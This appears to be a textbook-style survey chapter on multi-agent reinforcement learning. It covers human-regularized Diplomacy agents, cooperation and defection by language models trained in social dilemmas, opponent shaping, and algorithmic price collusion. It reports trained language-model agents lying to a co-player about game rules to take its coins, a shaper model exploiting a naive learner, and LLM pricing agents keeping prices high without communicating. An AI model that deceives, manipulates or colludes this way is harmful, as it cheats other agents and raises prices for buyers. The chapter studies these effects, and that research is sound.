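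If the problem is unshared conventions, an agent that will play with people needs to learn theirs. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human play. Each player in the agent's planning tries to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

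where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau_i$ is a network trained to imitate human moves, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's strategy $\pi_i$ differs from it. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After enough planning, the player chooses an action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's average score.

Suppose two ways of arranging an attack are equally good and people choose the first 90% of the time. The player will do the same, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the second is better by one percentage point of score, a player with $\lambda=0.1$ chooses it 10.9% of the time, while a player with $\lambda=0.0001$ practically always does. The player thus follows human habits where self-play would choose arbitrarily, but if the penalty is weak, it departs from them when another option scores higher.

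The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the players as having various values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1. Except in the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with the lowest of these values. It therefore predicts that the others will play somewhat like people and searches for a strong reply.

Without the penalty, an agent that began with networks trained on human games still moved away from human play as it continued to train by ordinary self-play. In a mixed population of computer agents, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus.

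Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%. An agent trained to best-respond to imitated human play averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%, close to an equal one-seventh share.

Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors were three or four percentage points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with this uncertainty, but the gap between Diplodocus and the third agent isn't. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

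The penalty helps an agent coordinate with people, but it doesn't remove the incentive to defect in a social dilemma. Suppose people cooperated half the time in the single-round prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Because defecting earns 1 more, an agent with $\lambda=1$ would cooperate about 27% of the time, and one with $\lambda=0.1$ would almost never cooperate.

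## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Most of the neural networks described so far began with random weights, so they had no learned behavior when training started. A large language model starts with behavior learned from a vast amount of human writing and, usually, from further training to be helpful. Many such models cooperate in social dilemmas before anyone trains them on the games. In the experiments so far, naive training against another learner erodes this cooperation.

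### How models play without training on the game

Researchers usually study these habits by describing the game to a model in a prompt, reporting the outcome of each round and asking for its next move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Nicoló Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of prompts and newer models.

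Language models often cooperate conditionally. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against simple programs. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with a generous program and 17.7% with an extortionate one. In the last round against the generous program, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites work by Elif Akata and colleagues, among others, as evidence that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for language models as for people.

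Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have sometimes cooperated less than other models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game. Each contributed token became 1.6 tokens, split equally among the player's group, so a contributor in a group of seven got back only about 0.23 of a token. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview did so in 51%, though o1-preview played only one run. Four models without extended reasoning never contributed so little. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often calculate the payoffs of a single turn and defect as a result.

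These models date from early 2025, and newer ones vary widely. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models would give up some of their own payoff to warn another agent of a hidden danger. When the warning helped the pair but left the model itself worse off, Claude Fable 5 gave it 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 46.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol never gave the warning when it would lose slightly more than it would get back. The models understood the payoffs almost perfectly, so mistakes in arithmetic don't explain the differences. But when Fable 5 played with a copy of itself instead of a scripted partner, it rarely made even a moderate sacrifice to give the warning.

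All these experiments measure the strategy a model has before it is trained on the game. A prompted model's weights don't change during play, so its reactions to earlier rounds are part of one fixed strategy, just as retaliation is part of tit-for-tat. Learning dynamics describe how the strategy changes when training rewards higher payoffs. A model can start out cooperative and still have a payoff gradient that points towards defection. Experiments in which prompted language models set prices have the same limitation.

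### Three games for pairs of language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how training affects these habits in three two-player games, each ten rounds long.

The first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. This game is probably in the language models' training data, so the prompt left out its name and called the moves A and B.

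In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values every item of a given kind at either 1 or 10, and both players see all the values. They claim items simultaneously, and if the claims for one kind add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the claims. Claiming everything earns a player the most in a single round, whatever the other player does. Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob. If both claim all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to Alice and 5 to Bob. If Bob claims none, he gives up 5 and Alice gains 50. Players who both claim everything average 82.5 each per round, compared with 127.5 if they leave each item to whoever values it more and split equally the items they value the same.

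Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and ten coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends a message and then claims coins under the same rule. Two greedy players average 27.5 each per round, while two honest players who leave all the coins to the winning hand average 50 each. A player who cooperates gives up 2.5 per round on average and gives the co-player 25 more. The choice between these two strategies is therefore a donation game with a benefit ten times the cost.

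### What naive training does to cooperation

Piche and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against a copy of itself and learned by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. In its usual form, GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. It doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

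This is expensive in a game of many rounds, because every prompt contains the earlier play and the method would need several continuations of each. Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of $K$ complete games with the same random seed, so that the players faced the same sequence of values or hands. If $G_t^{(k)}$ is a player's discounted payoff from round $t$ to the end of game $k$, its advantage in that round is

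$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G_t^{(m)}.$$

Suppose a player earns 12, 12, 12 and 20 from a given round onwards in four games. Its advantage is +8 in the last game and about −2.7 in each of the others, so the update reinforces what it did in the last game. The calculation leaves out how the game will change the co-player's next update, so the player is still a naive learner.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every model's average payoff started above the greedy level of 1 per round and gradually fell to it. The evidence that models lost cooperative habits is weaker in the two negotiation games. Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before falling back, but Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play. By the end, players in Split No-Comm claimed as much as they could of every item, even items they valued less than the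 co-player did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands to each other truthfully but still claimed all the coins.

A habit of cooperating does little to prevent models from learning to defect under this kind of training. With the textbook payoffs, a player gains 1 by defecting against a defector and 2 by defecting against a cooperator. A co-player that cooperates out of habit therefore makes defection more attractive, unless it also punishes defection. In Trust-and-Split, mild punishment should be enough to deter defection because the benefit of cooperating is so much larger than the sacrifice, but the models still became greedy.

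### The Advantage Alignment term

LOLA adds the co-player's next learning step to the update, but Piche and colleagues considered it impractical for language models because its computational cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. They used Advantage Alignment instead, which Juan Duque and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It assumes that the co-player tends to choose actions with higher long-run payoffs. A player can then encourage a helpful action by making sure that the co-player does well after taking it. Where the naive update multiplies the gradient of the player's move by its own advantage $A^1_t$, Advantage Alignment multiplies it by

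$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well player 1 has done so far compared with expectations, with recent rounds counting most. $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage in the current round, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The term reinforces moves that are good for the co-player if player 1 has been doing well, and moves that hurt the co-player if player 1 has been doing badly.

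The values for the prisoner's dilemma are $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose that cooperating in round 2 has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +1.5 for the co-player. If player 1's advantage in round 1 was +1, the new term adds about 0.61, and the total of 0.11 makes cooperation more likely. If it was −1, the new term subtracts about 0.61, and the total of −1.11 makes cooperation less likely. The naive update would discourage cooperation equally in both cases.

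Duque and colleagues showed that LOLA's influence term can also be estimated from products of the two players' advantages. They proved that their method preserves Nash equilibria as well, so training can still settle on mutual defection.

Piche and colleagues also had their models play half of the training games against earlier versions of themselves. They then removed one component at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with three random seeds for each version:

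| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier versions as co-players | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games from the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Without the term, the models learned greedy policies in every run of every game. The other two components help the method in particular games but don't produce cooperation by themselves. The comparison resembles the one between LOLA and naive learning, except that the policy is a language model instead of five probabilities.

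The same comparison suggests that the fixed length of the games did not by itself cause the defection. A model that sees the history can count to ten, and backward induction from a known last round predicts defection throughout, but the versions with and without the term both played ten rounds and only one of them defected. The cooperative pairs averaged 2.96. They would have averaged 2.8 if they had defected in the last round alone, so they usually cooperated even then. Piche and colleagues also report the same results for games of random length, but they give no figures.

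### Shared rewards and exploitation

Changing the reward is simpler than changing the update. Piche and colleagues trained other Qwen models with ordinary GRPO but rewarded each player with the sum of both payoffs. They then matched the different kinds of agent in Trust-and-Split, using eight training seeds:

| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 27.5 | 27.5 |
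| Summed-reward and summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward and naive | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and naive | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

When agents trained on the summed reward played each other, their average score came within 0.1 of the highest possible. The model can therefore play the game well, and the naive agents' low score comes from their incentives. The same check helped to interpret the results in Harvest and Clean Up.

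Against naive agents, however, the summed-reward agents earned less than greedy players earn against each other. An agent that claimed every coin with the winning hand and none with the losing one would have averaged 25 against a greedy co-player. The summed-reward agents earned 17.5, so they probably sometimes gave up coins even when the coins were worth more to them. Their training had not prepared them for a co-player with a different goal.

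Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn a somewhat lower joint payoff but are harder to exploit. They lost little to naive agents and took moderate advantage of summed-reward agents. In the sample games that Piche and colleagues published, an agent responds to a greedy claim with greedy claims of its own and cooperates again when the co-player does.

Its protection also held against a co-player that was still learning. Piche and colleagues froze the trained agent and trained a new naive learner to maximise its own payoff against it. The learner came to cooperate, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's learner had with approximate tit-for-tat. When the frozen co-player was instead OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the learner started to exploit it after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the much larger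 model accepted this. A learner did the same to GPT-5 nano in a single run. Lying helps the learner in these matches because the co-player acts on the message, whereas a naive agent gains nothing by lying to a copy of itself that will claim every coin regardless.

A prompt can't easily replace this training. When Piche and colleagues instructed a model without it to play tit-for-tat, the model mostly did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the negotiation games.

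Another approach penalises outcomes that designers want to avoid. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) subtract penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming third parties from the GRPO reward. They point out that a penalty has no effect if it is the same for every game in a group, because GRPO only compares games within the group. Their model trains against fixed sets of opponents, so the experiments don't show what happens when two such learners adapt to each other.

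### How far these results reach

Advantage Alignment failed in some runs, with two of the eight seeds ending at the greedy payoff in each of the two negotiation games. Those two seeds account for most of the shortfall in Trust-and-Split, since the overall average of 41.6 implies that the other six averaged about 46. One seed was also unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words during play stopped matching those the training program calculated, and its answers began to break the required format. These are technical faults, so some of the failures may have had little to do with incentives.

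All the successful runs used Qwen 2.5. Olmo 3, a model from another family, diverged in all three runs on Trust-and-Split, and its output became malformed. Piche and colleagues used the same settings as for Qwen, so better settings might help. The strength $\beta$ must also be chosen carefully, because if it is too large, agents can increase the new term by making their own advantages negative. Training also requires each learner to know the co-player's advantages, which a competitor would be unlikely to reveal.

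The agents in each match also came from training runs with the same seed number, so when Advantage Alignment agents played each other, they were copies from the same run. Separately trained copies of DORA did badly together in Diplomacy, and these results don't rule out a similar problem for Advantage Alignment. Its partial cooperation with summed-reward agents, which were trained separately, is modest evidence against this.

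Piche and colleagues tested language models only in two-player games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for larger groups that adds one alignment term for each co-player. In a large group, though, punishing one defector can also hurt the cooperators.

### Steering a co-player that is still learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces ShapeLLM, which extends earlier shaping methods such as M-FOS and SHAPER. It has one language model update less often than its opponent, instead of adding a new term to its update. Both players are copies of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and they play a series of five games of 20 rounds each. One copy, the naive learner, updates its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, updates only after the whole series, to maximise its total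 payoff, so its reward reflects how its play changed the naive learner during the series. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome since the series began.

After training, each pair played 100 test games. These are average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive learner with the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
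| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an altered payoff for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The first column shows the familiar contrast, with payoffs near the equilibrium value of 0 in matching pennies and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. It also independently supports Piche and colleagues' main result, using a different model and training method (PPO). The moves kept the labels C and D here, so familiarity with the game did not prevent defection.

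In the prisoner's dilemma, both players often cooperated at first. The shaper soon cooperated less, held steady for a while at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating. The naive learner ended up with a reward of 0.10 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it 1. It may have failed to recover because it almost always cooperated, and so got little evidence that defecting gives a higher reward.

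Matching pennies shows that a zero-sum game is no protection for a naive learner either. It became predictable and lost nearly every round.

Shaping helped both players when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, nine in ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome. The shaper then led the naive learner to cooperate too, even though the learner still had a reason to defect. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this made it an equilibrium for the shaper to cooperate while the other player defected. Piche and colleagues' summed-reward agents had the same weakness.

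In a control experiment, one naive learner received a summary of the current game but not the shaper's training schedule, and the summary alone did not produce shaping. The experiments used one small model whose every move was a single token, so the players could not persuade or threaten each other in words. Each shaper also faced a naive learner, so the experiments did not test how two shaping language models would affect each other.

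### Learning within the game

Standard reinforcement learning may still lead to cooperation if the co-players are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used it to train sequence models, the class of networks that includes language models, against a diverse set of co-players. The models learned to identify their co-players during a game and adapt their play, and they learned to cooperate without built-in assumptions about how others learn.

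This is compatible with the failure of naive learning in other settings. If a co-player adapts within the game, its adaptation is part of its current strategy, so an ordinary payoff gradient can reflect the effect of influencing it.

Piche and colleagues' tests suggest that the variety of opponents has to be substantial. Without the Advantage Alignment term, their models remained greedy even when half of their games were against earlier versions of themselves. Those versions all came from the same training run, and most had probably already learned to be greedy.

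## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Two competing sellers face a repeated social dilemma. Each can raise its own profit by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do. Q-learners that set prices in simulated markets often keep prices high instead. In Germany, margins rose at petrol stations after rival stations adopted pricing software. This kind of cooperation benefits sellers at the expense of buyers.

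### Undercutting as defection

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learners compete in a standard economic model of a market. In their main version, two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit set prices at the same time in every period. The products are close substitutes, so the cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sells to a share

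$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}$$

of the buyers. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing.

In the equilibrium of a single period, both sellers charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each. If these were the only two prices, the sellers would earn the following profits:

| | Seller 2: 1.92 | Seller 2: 1.47 |
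|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: 1.92 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| Seller 1: 1.47 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the high price is cooperation and the low price is defection. When both sellers switch from the low price to the high one, their combined profit rises from 0.45 to 0.67, while the buyers' welfare, by the usual measure for this demand formula, falls from 0.72 to 0.33. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain, so mutual defection is better for buyers and sellers combined.

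### What the Q-learners did

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 possible prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92, and a memory of both sellers' prices in the previous period. Each seller had its own table of 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers began by choosing at random and explored less over time, but in the most closely studied setting they still explored about 14% of the time after half a million periods. A run ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

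The profit gain measures where the sellers ended up between competition and monopoly:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ is its profit in the single-period equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is its profit at monopoly prices. Over 1,000 runs in the main setting, the average gain was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per seller. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration schedule, and the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%.

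To find out what kept prices high, they took trained pairs of sellers and forced one to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers otherwise followed their learned strategies. The rival responded by lowering its price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was small or large. This response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

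After one seller was forced to cut its price slightly, it cut the price further in the next period, as if taking part in its own punishment. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices simply drifting back to their resting point would not first move farther away from it. The pattern resembles a slower version of the Pavlov strategy. Grim trigger never appeared, probably because an exploratory price cut would have trapped the sellers at low prices.

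High profits mostly disappeared when learners could not gain from punishment. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for about 12 percentage points of that. Learners without memory also made only modest gains.

### Training time and different rivals

At the midpoint of the tested parameters, the learners took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 97 years for a seller that changes its price once an hour. But profits start to rise much earlier, and a firm can train its algorithm in a simulation before using it.

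A strategy that a seller learns in a simulation may be of limited use against a different rival. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. They recovered most of their profits in less than a tenth of the original training time. Separately trained copies of DORA had a similar coordination problem in Diplomacy.

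*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested a more advanced class of algorithms in the same kind of market. In some runs, they learned collusive strategies that were best responses to each other, and they learned them much faster than Q-learners do. The paper also argues that sellers can't learn to collude while their rivals price entirely at random, because a random rival does not punish price cuts.

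Collusion persisted under several changes to the market. The profit gain was still 71% when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random, and many price cuts then became profitable. But every seller in these tests used Q-learning. A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes an experiment in which a deep Q-network exploited a slower, ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

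According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners do not collude if they explore enough, and collusion can break down when sellers use their trained strategies in a different market. The survey also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, which limits how far any of these simulations apply to real markets.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

High prices may also persist because a learner has not learned that a lower price would earn it more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among Q-learners that could not remember past prices, and among others that maximized only current profit. The prospect of punishment could not have deterred either kind from cutting prices. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call such outcomes spurious collusion and investigate how they arise.

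The market has identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2, so the cheaper seller gets every buyer. If both sellers charge 1.50, each earns 0.25, but a seller that moves one step down the price grid earns about 0.41. Two sellers without memory should therefore keep undercutting each other until they are one step above cost, at about 1.07.

The outcome depended on how the learners explored. With random exploration that gradually faded, prices almost always reached 1.07. When learners did not explore at random but started with very high estimates for every price, prices ended well above cost. These learners tried new prices only because each price they tried earned less than estimated, and they stopped before finding out that undercutting would be profitable. Giving the learners a one-period memory made no difference when their discount factor was close to 0.

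Patient learners with memory and random exploration earned more than 80% of monopoly profits, and they punished forced price cuts. In the spurious cases, no such punishment protected the high prices. This supports the 2020 interpretation, because the learners in that study were also patient, had memory and explored at random. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem also relies on optimistic starting values, but there they lead to Pavlov, an equilibrium of their main game.

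A learner that updates its estimates for all prices at once is less prone to spurious collusion, but it needs information about the market to work out what the prices it didn't charge would have earned. Asker and colleagues found that such learners still reached genuine collusion in markets where it was possible.

The test for punishment has its own weaknesses. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that the algorithms from the 2020 experiments also punish price increases. Calvano and colleagues find this puzzling but still regard the algorithms' behavior as genuine collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests for punishment can miss one form of high pricing by Q-learners. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) audits the punishment mechanism in Q-learning sellers. Buyers pay the high price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, but a rival can profit from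 undercutting only if it is spurious.

### High prices without threats

Two no-regret learners play each pricing round much as they play the one-shot dilemma. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), several families of these algorithms provably reach the single-period equilibrium, where prices are competitive.

The result changes if only one seller uses such an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that if one seller adopts any no-regret algorithm and the other then chooses a strategy that is at least roughly optimal against it, prices come close to monopoly levels even when neither strategy contains a threat.

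A small example shows how prices can stay high in this way. Suppose two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and buyers pay up to 1. Seller 2 draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each period, regardless of what seller 1 does. If seller 1 charges $p$, it undercuts seller 2 with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. The best price is 1/2, so if seller 1 is a no-regret learner, it learns to charge about that much and earns 1/4. Seller 2 earns 1/8, and buyers pay 0.375 on average. Under competition, the price and both profits would be 0.

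Seller 2 could earn more for a while by always charging just under one half, but seller 1 would then learn to lower its price too. The high price therefore depends on one seller anticipating what the other will learn, as in opponent shaping. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that researchers increasingly distinguish high algorithmic prices in general from collusion, where several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices high.

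### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical obstacles to collusion between Q-learners: they need long training, and a competitor may exploit them. Language models remove both obstacles. A firm can give a language model instructions in ordinary words and use it immediately.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models. At least one kept prices above the single-period equilibrium both with two sellers and with three. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms and chose how much of several goods to produce. The models remembered earlier rounds and divided the markets among themselves without communicating.

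Most studies have used identical or nearly identical sellers, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), but real sellers may use different models, instructions and information. Like other experiments with prompted models, these studies also provide little evidence about naive learning. Training two such models on their own profits could erode their cooperation, as it did in Piche and colleagues' games, and buyers would then benefit.

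### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known field evidence. It covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce that they had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarize how the study identified adopters of pricing algorithms. For each station, the researchers found the week with the sharpest change in each of four patterns: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.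 An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used three patterns and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, so the number depends on the definition.

Stations that adopted the software might have had rising margins anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for its headquarters' support, and estimated the effect of the adoption that this support predicted. This method works only if headquarters' support affected a station's margin through adoption alone. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

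Margins rose much more at stations with nearby rivals than at those without. This suggests that better demand forecasts, which should help both, do not fully explain the increase. Margins also depended on how many stations in a market adopted. In the first version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins in two-station markets did not change if only one station adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For markets with two or three stations that all adopted, Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40%, while a talk for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30%.

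In markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices. Their response to price increases did not change. Undercutting brings little extra profit if a rival matches the cut at once.

The higher margins may have taken time to develop. Econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020) reports that the researchers suggested the algorithms took about a year to learn. With hourly price changes, a year contains 8,760 periods, about 1% of what Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed on average. If the suggestion is right, the stations must have used faster methods or started with some training. Clark and Ershov say that this kind of software first trains on past prices, sales and costs.

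Nobody outside the companies observed the algorithms, so the study can't show that they learned to collude. A programmed rule to match price cuts could produce the same immediate responses. Rival stations may also have bought software from the same company, which could have coordinated their prices. Harrington (2024) says that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. Assad and colleagues' results are good evidence that adoption by competing stations raised their margins, but much weaker evidence about how learning algorithms behave.

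### Why sellers escape mutual defection

The simulated markets contradict the claim that naive learning generally ends in mutual defection. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did not account for how they influenced a rival's learning, and they did not share a Q-table, as the players in Bertrand and colleagues' proof do. They still kept most of the profit that competition would have removed, usually by punishing price cuts.

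The payoffs make this easier than in the standard iterated prisoner's dilemma. A seller gains about 0.07 from the most profitable cut below the monopoly price and loses 0.11 from one later period at competitive prices. In most of the gradient experiments, the gain and the loss were equal.

Sellers can also cooperate a little at a time. If one seller raises its price from the competitive level of 1.47 to 1.50, it loses about 0.0007 per period and its rival gains about 0.011. The rival's gain is 17 times the seller's loss, compared with twice the loss in the standard dilemma. A seller near the competitive price therefore needs very little reciprocity from its rival to profit from charging more.

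The learning method also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Naive gradient learners mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but Calvano and colleagues cite a finding by K. Frick that actor-critic algorithms, a kind of policy-gradient method, can also learn genuine collusion. The two groups of experiments differ in payoffs, number of actions and exploration, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the learning rule.

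Naive sellers reach mutual defection in some of these markets. Pairs of suitable no-regret learners price competitively, and so do Q-learners that explore enough at random but either have no memory or ignore future profit. In each case, sellers earn less than they could by cooperating, and buyers pay less.
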